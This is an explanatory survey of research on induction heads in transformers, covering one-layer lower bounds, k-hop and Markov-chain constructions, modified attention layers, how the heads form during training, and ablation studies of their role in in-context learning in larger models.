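A is the sum of the values at Alice's positions, each multiplied by the exponential of its attention score, and Z_A is the sum of those exponentials. B and Z_B are the corresponding sums for Bob's positions and the final "?". The query comes from this "?", which Alice and Bob both know. In a single layer, the key and value at a position depend only on the position and its token, so Alice can calculate A and Z_A without knowing i*.

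She sends Bob the average A/Z_A, which is m numbers, and log Z_A, which is one more, each rounded to 3p bits. Bob adds the other terms, gets the head's output to p bits of precision, and runs the rest of the network. With h heads, the message is Chmp bits long for some constant C. Since it has to contain at least k bits,

hmp ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

The size of a one-layer solution, hmp, must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence, written hmp = Ω(n). A bigger MLP doesn't help, because the argument already lets Bob apply any function to the heads' outputs. Adding a second attention layer helps because, by that layer, Alice's positions have taken in information from Bob's. The keys at her positions then depend on i*, so Alice can no longer compute her share alone.

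Sanford and colleagues describe the one-layer size as "exponentially larger" than the two-layer size. The one-layer size grows linearly with n, while the two-layer size grows with log n, and n is an exponential function of log n. When a sequence goes from a thousand tokens to a million, the two-layer network needs about twice as many bits of precision, and the lower bound for one layer rises a thousandfold.

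Other theorists reached similar results at about the same time. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), by Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou, also uses communication complexity to show that a single layer struggles to compute f(g(x)) when the prompt lists the values of f and g. But the argument with Alice and Bob works only for one layer. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) explains why. However the tokens are divided between them, some small two-layer transformer can check whether Alice's half is identical to Bob's, which two people can't do with a short message. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach to more layers, for the task of computing a longer chain of composed functions. It uses more players and builds up, one layer at a time, sets of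 inputs that the players cannot yet tell apart.

### Following a chain of matches

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, made the induction task harder by repeating it. In their k-hop task, the network takes the answer to one induction step, finds the previous occurrence of *that* token, and so on, k times. Their example is the string

baebcabebdea

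The last letter is a. Its previous occurrence is in sixth place, followed by b, so one hop gives b. The nearest b before that one is in fourth place, followed by c, so two hops give c. There is no earlier c, so three hops give ⊥.

Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with k or n is enough for k hops, though one would expect them to take about k steps. Six layers, for example, are enough for anything from 16 to 31 hops. This is possible because the transformer works on every position at once. After two layers, each position stores where one hop from it leads. In the next layer, it attends to the position it would hop to and copies the destination stored there, which makes two hops, and the layer after makes four.

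Sanford and colleagues also gave evidence that transformers can't solve the k-hop task with far fewer layers, though it depends on a conjecture from distributed computing. In the Massively Parallel Computation model, many machines with little memory each exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that the number of rounds these machines need to tell a ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2 grows at least as fast as log n. Sanford and colleagues showed that the machines can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. A much shallower transformer that solved the k-hop task would therefore let them tell the rings apart faster than the conjecture allows. The result covers only networks in which the number of heads times the width stays below k, and only long chains, where k grows as a power of n, so it doesn't establish anything about two or three hops.

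For other kinds of network, they proved limits that need no conjecture:

| Network | What k hops require |
|---|---|
| Transformer | ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and constant width are enough |
| Recurrent network, or a state-space model such as Mamba | at least k layers, or a width of order n/k⁶ |
| Transformer with a low-rank approximation of attention, such as Performer | at least k layers, or a size of order n/k⁶ |
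| One-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps | at least k written tokens, or a size of order n/k⁶ |

A recurrent network reads the text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. If the summary leaves out an item the network needs later, the network can't retrieve it, whereas attention can look anywhere in the text at every layer. Mamba trains differently but works like a recurrent network when it runs, so it has the same limit.

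The difference is real, but the k⁶ makes the limits weak in practice. In a text of a million tokens, n/k⁶ is about 15,600 for two hops, 244 for four and 1 for ten. The limit for ten hops also doesn't apply to a recurrent network with ten layers. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes a faster form of attention that keeps the advantage. It solves the k-hop task with a number of layers proportional to log k and a width that grows more slowly than the length of the text.

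Sanford and colleagues' training results matched the theory. They trained transformers of two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops. Transformers with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16, as the formula predicts. The trained networks' attention patterns also closely matched intermediate hops in the proof's construction.

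### Markov chains of any order

Another way to extend the task is to match more context. In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last k symbols. Given a sequence from a chain it has never seen, a network can estimate those probabilities by finding every earlier occurrence of the last k symbols and counting which symbols followed. With k = 1, this is the averaging version of induction.

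In early 2024, two groups led by Benjamin Edelman and Eshaan Nichani studied this problem in two-layer transformers. Their results suggested that the first layer needs k heads, one to look back one step, one to look back two, and so on. Edelman's group reported that models with a single head did no better than a model that uses only the last symbol. But in *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024), Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues trained models for longer and found that, with one head per layer, two layers learned chains of order 4 and three layers learned order 8, the highest they tried.

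Rajaraman and colleagues first tried to explain this with attention alone. Each layer can double the stretch of text that a position has information about, so the number of layers needs to grow only with log k. Their formula, ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉, gives one layer for k = 1, where the paper uses two, so it seems to leave out the layer that does the matching. They also showed that if every head below the last layer attends purely by position, two attention-only layers with one head each can't match four symbols. Their trained two-layer model had learned to match four, which suggests that parts of the network other than attention help.

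With those parts, a head can compress the last k symbols into a single vector by adding them up with different weights, so that different contexts produce different vectors. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a list of numbers, then brings all the vectors to the same length. Without it, a long vector could score higher than the correct match. Rajaraman and colleagues needed three layers: one to encode the k symbols ending at each position, one to encode the k symbols before it, and one to match the two.

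*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for any order. The new step is to let the MLP between the attention layers do the work of the missing layer. Suppose k = 2 and the text ends in b, a, c. The first layer gives the last position a weighted sum of the two symbols *before* it:

v = 3a + 9b

To predict what follows c, the network needs the code for "a, c" instead. The oldest symbol always has more weight than all the others together, so a ReLU with the right threshold can pick out b. The MLP subtracts 9b and adds the current symbol:

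u = c + 3a

At any earlier position just after "a, c", the first layer has stored 3c + 9a, which is three times u. After normalisation the two are identical, so the second-layer head attends there.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for a single layer to do the induction task with contexts of three symbols, its heads and dimensions must grow almost in proportion to the length of the sequence. Two is therefore the right number of layers for chains of any order, but the precision has to rise with the order, k, because the weights in the sum are powers of three. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, which is fewer than 3¹¹ (177,147).

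### Induction in one layer with a modified attention layer

Several groups have built transformers that perform induction in one layer. An early example was Anthropic's model with smeared keys, which blend each key with the one before. In the proof above, smearing puts Bob's token eᵢ into the key at Alice's position fᵢ, so Alice can no longer calculate her share of the attention and the argument doesn't apply. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) points out that shifting the keys by one position is equivalent to adding an earlier layer that contains a perfect previous-token head, so the model still takes both steps, but the designer has built in one of them.

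Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, let each head learn its own mixture for both keys and values:

K̂ = α₁K + α₂ Shift(K)

V̂ = β₁V + β₂ Shift(V)

Shift moves everything one position later. A head that uses only shifted keys and unshifted values is an induction head, and needs half the width of the two-layer construction. On random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, one such layer learned induction perfectly and much faster than two ordinary layers. It was no better at memorising fixed three-token patterns, as expected, since these don't require looking anything up. Xu and colleagues also trained models of 2.9 and 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster learning, but the dataset was private, so others can't repeat the comparison on it.

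Canon layers mix each position with the few before it, usually over a window of four tokens. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), an ordinary one-layer transformer needed a width of 128 to recall items from sequences of length 500. A width of 16 was enough with Canon layers or a second attention layer. A sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tests Canon layers in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Those transformers also apply their position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, and the large runs don't separate the effects of the two changes.

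Kingsuk Maitra of the chipmaker Qualcomm proposed a design that uses differences. In Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, each query and key moves away from its predecessor by an amount γ:

q̂ₜ = qₜ + γ(qₜ − qₜ₋₁)

On a recall task, one layer of this kind reached 83.4% accuracy, while a standard layer reached 1.2%, which is chance. Maitra describes the operation in terms of Hamiltonian mechanics and says it doesn't contradict the earlier two-layer finding, because it gives attention access to something that standard attention lacks. The explanation of how it works is less convincing. Maitra singles out the product of the previous query and the previous key, which is large when the tokens before two positions match. That would find an earlier copy of the current token, but induction needs the token after that copy. The useful term is the product of the current query and the previous key.

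Later experiments support this reading. In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) applied the change to queries and keys separately. Changing only the queries gave below-chance accuracy, while changing only the keys gave 0.949, higher than the 0.811 from changing both. They concluded that changing only the keys is better for induction. They also state that their design avoids the premise of Sanford and colleagues' proof and leaves the bound intact.

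Their other results are mixed. In a 12-layer model with 91 million parameters, induction appeared in all three training runs, after an average of 717 steps. With standard attention, it appeared in two of three runs, after an average of 2,700 steps. Three runs is a small sample, and the effect disappeared when γ rose above about 0.9 at the same learning rate. On another version of the task, in very small models, standard attention did best at every depth they tried.

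### What the theorems say about trained models

The one-layer theorem explains an observation that Anthropic could only report, but its bound is weak for a single layer the size of those in the smallest GPT-2. Such a layer has 12 heads that output 64 numbers each, so hmp is 12,288 with 16-bit numbers. Alice sends at least 3p bits per number, so C is at least 3, and the bound rules out induction only on sequences longer than about 74,000 tokens. A realistic vocabulary strengthens the argument, because one token out of 50,000 carries almost 16 bits, while each of Alice's carried only one. The limit then falls to a little under 5,000 tokens, which is still several times the 1,024 that GPT-2 can read.

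The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a layer of ordinary size from performing induction on texts of ordinary length, as the one-layer model with a width of 128 did. When Xu and colleagues trained a standard layer with a width of 1,024 on their own version of the task, it learned poorly. Such a failure may mean that no good weights exist or that training didn't find them, and an experiment alone can't show which. The Markov results are a reason for caution, because an apparent limit on single-head models disappeared with longer training.

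The constructions have the opposite weakness, because training may never reach the weights they describe. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds its solution, but the proof covers only chains of order one in a simplified network. Checking whether trained models use the same method requires looking inside them, as two studies from 2026 did. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports a version of the two-step circuit in a small transformer trained on sequences of this kind. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* examines a language model trained on ordinary web text and describes the same division as "write-then-read". Some heads apply one fixed rule at every position, such as recording the previous token, and induction heads in later layers use that information in a way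 that depends on the text.

A model with dozens of layers has room for many copies of this circuit, so the two-layer requirement hardly constrains it. Maitra and colleagues accept this, and chose models of 4 to 92 million parameters because an extra layer takes a larger share of the compute at that size.

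## How does an induction head form during training?

A two-layer network can contain an induction head, but training has to find the right weights. In Anthropic's models the heads appeared within a short stretch of training, and Olsson and colleagues left the cause open. The sudden appearance is puzzling because gradient descent works in small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss at that moment. A previous-token head barely reduces the loss until a later head uses its output, and an induction head has nothing to match against until a previous-token head supplies it. At first, gradient descent therefore gets only a weak signal to build either.

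Most outside explanations come from small networks and artificial tasks, because these let researchers rerun training with one thing changed.

### Which parts have to form together?

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened on a two-layer attention-only transformer during training. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The network had to give that character's label. The researchers used 50 characters and five labels, and shuffled the labels for every sequence so that memorising them didn't help. The network soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

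A toy model that Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris had proposed, and that Singh and colleagues extended, shows how such a plateau can arise. Suppose the output is a product of three quantities, all of which the network must learn. With single numbers in place of the paper's vectors, and a target of 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc), which is tiny while b and c are tiny. If all three numbers start at 0.01, they take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. If c is fixed at 1 from the start, a and b take about 4. If b and c are both fixed at 1, a takes about 0.7 and rises smoothly with no plateau.

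At every training step, Singh and colleagues replaced chosen activations in the transformer with the ones a finished circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learned. They call this clamping and took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control neurons with light. They kept only the strongest of the eight second-layer heads.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
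|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
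| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to form together: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. Experiments with different data support treating matching and copying as separate. Matching took longer to learn with more characters, and copying took longer with more labels, but neither change slowed the other part. Both changes delayed the jump. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they didn't train a language model to test this.

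The induction heads were also highly redundant. The strongest head could solve about 98% of cases alone, and the other seven together could do the same without it. Each of the eight could learn the task by itself, but later in training, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning. Experiments that delete one head at a time can therefore mislead, because a head can look useless when the remaining heads can still solve the task.

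### The order in which the weights learn

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, followed individual weight matrices instead. They generated text from the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger characters always had the same successor within a sequence. The researchers drew these successors afresh for every sequence, so a model could infer them only from context. A two-layer transformer predicted them with 95% accuracy when the triggers varied between sequences, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

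Bietti and colleagues then simplified the network until three matrices did the work of the induction circuit, one for the previous-token head, one for matching and one for the output. They treated each as an associative memory:

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

Such a matrix stores pairs of vectors, as Smolensky's sums of fillers and roles do, and the input uᵢ retrieves vⱼ with strength αᵢⱼ. At any point in training, the researchers could therefore count how many of the correct pairs each matrix had stored.

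The network learned the ordinary letter-pair frequencies first. In the induction circuit, the output matrix learned first, and the experiments suggest that matching came next and the previous-token head last. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix, training the other two matrices achieved nothing. The output matrix can learn first because attention starts out nearly uniform, so the second-layer head outputs an average over the whole context. The correct successor is certain to be in that average, because it has followed the trigger before, while other characters are no more common than usual. The average makes a poor prediction, but it is enough for the output matrix to learn which vector stands for which character. Attending to the right place helps only after that. For a simplified version with unlimited data, they proved that three gradient steps, one per matrix in this order,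 build the whole circuit. Their text had Shakespeare's statistics, but they did not test the order in a model trained on real language.

The previous-token head still has to learn to attend to the previous token. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), by Nichani's group, explains how this happens in a broader task, where each token depends on a "parent" earlier in the sequence. The parents' positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities differ. If each token has at most one parent, the gradient of the first attention layer computes the χ² mutual information between tokens, a measure of how far two tokens are from being independent. Information can only shrink as it passes along a chain of dependencies, so a token shares the most with its direct parent, and the first layer learns to attend there. In a Markov chain the parent is the previous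 token, so the layer learns a previous-token head. The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer trained on synthetic sequences.

Wang and colleagues calculated how long the plateau lasts. Their network had to do two things at once, copy the token from two places back and perform induction. It learned the first quickly, because that requires only attention by position, which responds directly to its parameter. Matching depends on a query weight multiplied by a key weight. Both start at a small value σ, and each grows in proportion to its present size:

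w(t) ≈ σeᶜᵗ

This kind of growth is invisible for a long time and then looks sudden. The rate c is inversely proportional to the sequence length L, so the plateau lasts for a time proportional to L log(1/σ). Doubling the sequence length therefore doubles the plateau, while a smaller starting weight extends it relatively little. Wang and colleagues also ran checks with transformers trained on natural language, but the formula describes a toy model with six trainable parameters.

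In their proof, the first layer finishes training before the second starts, which is the opposite of the order that Bietti and colleagues found. The proof assumes this order, so it can't show which one a network would follow if all its layers trained together, and the two results don't really conflict.

### From single tokens to pairs

Other experiments use Markov chains. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new chain for every training sequence, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the context. The network first predicted all symbols equally often, then used the frequency of each symbol in the context, and then switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. After the sequence "a b a b a", a network that counts single symbols would favor "a", which makes up three of the five, while one that counts pairs would favor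 "b", which has followed "a" both times. The head that counts pairs is called a statistical induction head, and it is the averaging version of the circuit.

Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the middle stage may delay the last one, because a network that already predicts moderately well from single symbols gains less from its first small steps towards predicting from pairs. Their evidence comes only from Markov chains. Stages of this kind also appear in the local learning coefficient, which singular learning theory uses to measure the complexity of a solution.

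Gautam Reddy had already traced the abruptness, in a few-shot classification task, to nested steps that the network learns one after another. Reddy, Cole Gibson and Wenping Cui later analyzed the jump from single symbols to pairs in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They used the symmetry of the task to reduce a two-layer transformer to eight parameters plus some position weights. They found that two of these dominate: δ, which measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and β, which measures how strongly the second layer attends to matches.

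On the plateau both are zero, and a rough calculation suggests that neither helps without the other. A more careful one finds two weak effects. In a random chain, the next symbol is slightly more likely than average to repeat the one before the current symbol, so looking one step back helps a little on its own. Matching also helps a little. Before the first layer focuses on anything, it stores at each position an average of the symbols so far, and just after an earlier copy of the current symbol, that average contains slightly more of it than usual. For a sequence of length N the two parameters therefore drift upwards at the rates

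dβ/dt ≈ I(1 + ½ + … + 1/N) / 3N

dδ/dt ≈ F / 3N

where I and F are positive constants that depend on the chains. Once β and δ are large enough, the exponentials in the attention formula amplify them, and the loss drops as if off a cliff.

Replacing the second-to-last symbol with a random one removes the effect that pushes δ up directly, so the theory predicts that δ will then grow with the square of time instead of in proportion to it, and it did. The theory also predicts that the head takes a time proportional to N/log N to form if the network trains only on the last prediction in each sequence. Going from 256 to 1,024 symbols would then take a little over three times as long. The formula also held in a small standard transformer, but only with plain gradient descent and a simple way of encoding position. The researchers say that more sophisticated optimisers, which language models use,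 introduce effects the theory leaves out.

### A Bayesian derivation of the jump

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, asked which attention pattern is most probable after a network has seen a given number of examples, without modeling the training steps. Their task covers only the first half of the circuit. The input is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and a single attention head must output the previous token at each position.

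The derivation starts by giving every weight a Gaussian prior, which makes small weights more probable than large ones. After P training sequences, Bayes's rule gives each attention pattern G a probability proportional to e^(−S(G)), so the most probable pattern is the one that minimises S. Averaging over all the other weights leaves

S(G) = ½ yᵀ(K_G + σ²I)⁻¹y + (prior cost of G) + smaller terms

Here y is the list of correct outputs, σ² is the noise assumed in them, I is the identity matrix, and K_G describes which outputs a network with pattern G tends to produce. The first term is low when G makes the correct outputs likely, and the prior term is low when the attention weights are small.

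All positions play the same part in this task, which leaves two patterns to consider: attending to every token equally and attending only to the previous one. Attention weights sum to one, so a single number s describes any mixture:

G = (1 − s) × (uniform attention) + s × (attention to the previous token)

This s is, up to a factor of √L, what Lavie and colleagues call the order parameter, a physicist's term for a quantity whose value shows which phase a system is in. At s = 0 the head averages the whole context, and at s = 1 it copies perfectly. For long sequences, and apart from a common factor, S becomes

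S(s) ≈ (1/g) ln²[(1 + Ls)/(1 − s)] − (P/σ²L) · ((V − 1)/V) · Ls² / (1 + Ls² + σ²LV/hP)

The constants g and h set how large the prior allows the attention and output weights to be, and σ² is now a rescaled noise level. The logarithm is the gap in attention scores required for the head to give the previous token its extra share s. The first term is the penalty for producing that gap, and the second is the benefit of fitting the data.

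For very small s, the penalty is about L²s²/g, while the benefit is at most about Ps²/σ². If P is well below L², a small step towards copying therefore adds more penalty than benefit, so there is a dip at near-uniform attention. At larger s, the penalty rises only as the square of a logarithm, so with enough data a second dip forms where the head copies. This second dip gets deeper as P grows. When the two are equally deep, the most probable value of s jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water.

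To locate it, Lavie and colleagues set S(s) equal to S(0). They approximate the solution at s = 1/√L, where the cost is about ln²L/4g, and solve for P:

P* ≈ (σ²L ln²L / 4g) · (V/(V − 1)) · [1 + √(1 + 4(V − 1)g / (h ln²L))]

The amount of data needed grows roughly as L ln²L, so increasing L from 25 to 50 tokens about triples it. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, jumped at about 300 sequences. The predicted boundary also held when the researchers varied L and V.

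The change was gradual with linear attention, which leaves out the exponentials and the normalisation. The head began to average the context at about 23 sequences in the theory and about 100 in the experiments, then slowly shifted to copying. The sharp jump therefore depends on the form of attention as well as the task.

The theory describes the effect of the amount of data, though, while Anthropic saw a jump over training time. Each point on these curves is a separate network that has finished training on P sequences. A language model sees new text at every step, so data and time increase together, but the theory does not follow a single run. Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no warning. During a training run there may well be one, since β and δ grow steadily throughout the plateau in the theory of Reddy's group. In this work, the Bayesian formula was tested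 only on the copying task, not on a language model.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* proves a theorem about the other half of the circuit, assuming a perfect previous-token head and studying how matching develops. The tokens are random vectors. The last one correlates with a single earlier vector, and the network must output the vector that followed that earlier one. If training drives the loss to zero, and some technical conditions hold, the matrix that compares queries with keys grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Its direction approaches the one that separates the correct match from all the others by the widest margin, so attention becomes more and more selective. The theorem describes how a head sharpens once it works. It does not explain the sudden drop in loss in deeper networks, which the researchers also saw in full transformers on this task, at the same moment as both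 kinds of head formed. A network trained only on these vectors could also learn to label handwritten characters after the researchers replaced just its input and output layers, so the circuit carries over to other data. They did not test the theorem on a language model.

### Competition for the same predictions

An induction head also competes with memorised facts. If "Turing" nearly always follows "Alan", a network can store the pair in its weights and predict "Turing" without using the context. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Musat, Pimentel and colleagues calculated how much this slows induction down. They proved that, for a broad class of artificial tasks, a transformer that starts within a small set of interpretable directions stays within it throughout training. In a network with two layers of one head each, this set has 28 dimensions,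 and four of them matter. Three correspond to looking one step back, matching and copying, the same parts that Singh and colleagues isolated. The fourth links a token directly to its usual partner.

The network learns the direct link first, and the link then handles most of the predictions that would have driven the induction head to form. Let r be the share of predictions about rare tokens, and v the share of the remaining ones in which a common token has an unusual partner. The gradient that builds the head shrinks to the fraction

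r + (1 − r)v

If both shares are 10%, only 19% of the gradient is left. By contrast, a relevant pair that appears b times in a long context makes the gradient about b times larger.

Induction circuits can also compete with each other. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can build the circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and mapped which circuit won. The borders between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and the other two were sharp, but the border between those two was not, probably because they share a previous-token head. Large starting weights in a circuit did not reliably predict that it would win. For instance, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 also seemed to need a large starting weight in the circuit in layers 2 and 3, perhaps because that held back the circuit in layers 1 and 3. These networks had no MLP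 layers and learned only synthetic tasks.

Reddy's group found a similar race between memorisation and induction when they limited the number of Markov chains in the training data. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them all and formed no induction head. Near that number, among 64 runs that differed only in their random seed, some formed a head early and others still had none after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction head to form. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which speeds up memorisation, raised that number about tenfold. So the circuit that starts to form first tends to prevail, even if the other would eventually have performed better. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, the head formed but memorisation later replaced it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context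 learning in transformers* does not test these thresholds on language models, which are trained on far more varied data.

### Predicting when the heads appear in language models

For language models the most direct evidence comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained GPT-2 models of 50 to 350 million parameters on web text, and added saved snapshots of Pythia models with up to 7 billion. The number of updates to the weights before induction heads appeared followed a simple formula:

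U ≈ 573,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences per update and C is the number of tokens per sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference.

Predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. The exponents seem to come from the same runs, so the correlation measures fit rather than success at predicting new runs. Both numbers also depend on B and C, which together varied by several orders of magnitude, and this alone would produce a high correlation. The fit stayed close when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with other random seeds, which is better evidence than the correlation.

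The formula and the theories based on synthetic tasks conflict on the effect of context length. Wang and colleagues and Reddy's group both predict that longer sequences delay the induction head. In language models, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens makes the head form after about 1,800 updates instead of 2,800, although the model reads more tokens in total, about 60 million. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right match harder to find but also provides more text per update and more repeated pairs, and that in natural language these benefits outweigh the added difficulty. The synthetic tasks lack most of these benefits.

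To test the role of repetition, they trained another 60 models on artificial text with the pair frequencies of web text. They varied how often a token recurs in the context (its frequency, p) and how often it then has the same successor as before (the reliability, q). Heads formed roughly when

q > 0.156 · p^(−0.378)

The old successor must return about 37% of the time if a tenth of all tokens are such recurrences, and about 89% of the time if only one in a hundred is. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense because a pair that recurs with a different successor gives the head nothing to copy. Aoyama and colleagues found this boundary using sequences of 64 tokens and did not use it to predict the outcome on a new natural corpus.

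Models that form induction heads earlier in training don't always reach a lower final loss. In one set of runs with 1,024-token contexts, larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the final loss was lowest at 64 sequences per update and rose beyond that.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) measures how much language models benefit from a short round of training on natural language before the main training. After 10 million words of the main training, models given this early training had 45% lower perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token) than models that started from random weights. The researchers then transplanted only the induction circuit from a model with the early training into an untrained one. This circuit consists of the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the first-layer components that feed them. After 30 million words, it gave about 80%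 of the benefit of transferring the whole model. But the whole model's advantage had shrunk to 1% by 300 million words, as the models that started from random weights caught up.

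## Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large models?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, but deleted the heads only from small models. Other researchers have since deleted them from models with up to 20 billion parameters, or changed the training of smaller models so that the heads form late or hardly at all. The results depend on how researchers define "in-context learning".

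### Falling loss and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they admitted that it "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest". They also wrote that it correlates on average with performance on few-shot tasks. For readers who take in-context learning to mean few-shot learning, the claim about induction heads depends on that correlation.

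Copying affects the two measures differently. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so a model that copies well will predict later tokens better without learning any task. But the answer to the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is Cairo, which isn't in the prompt, so a head that only copies can't supply it. Researchers call this kind of task abstractive, and call a task extractive if the answer is in the prompt.

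### Removing the heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning in the open models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens repeated four times and scored every head by how strongly it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 1% or 3% of heads with average outputs from unrelated text. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of 1,024 heads. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

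In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to label a fruit followed by an animal "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
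|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

A head can have several functions, and deleting it removes all of them. To isolate the matching, Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only each token's attention to tokens that had followed similar ones. On most tasks this hurt Llama-3-8B nearly as much as deleting the heads did, and it usually hurt InternLM2-20B more, so the matching itself matters.

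For ordinary language tasks, the researchers measured how much a model gains from ten examples compared with none. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of induction heads eliminated 63.8% of that gain, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. On hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

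These experiments show that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning in models of this size. But all the tasks involve classification, and the possible labels appear in the examples, so a model can answer by copying the right label. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that deleting one mechanism can't show whether others are needed too.

### Function vector heads

A function vector is a compact summary of a task. Researchers obtain one by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task, such as naming capitals, and adding up the averages. If they add this vector to a model's activations, the model tends to perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

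To find the heads that carry this summary, they shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer teach the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts. The head's score is

P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

Some of these heads are also induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in the model GPT-J, the highest-scoring heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as expected of induction heads. However, only some of them show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

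Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. Yet the scores were correlated, and a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Deleting the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove function vector heads.

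To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt deleted induction heads that weren't in the top 2% for function vectors, and function vector heads that weren't in the top 2% for induction. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, deleting these induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as deleting random heads. Deleting the function vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, deleting either kind had a similar effect.

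Anthropic measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, deleting induction heads reduced this improvement more than deleting function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Function vector heads mattered more on the few-shot measure.

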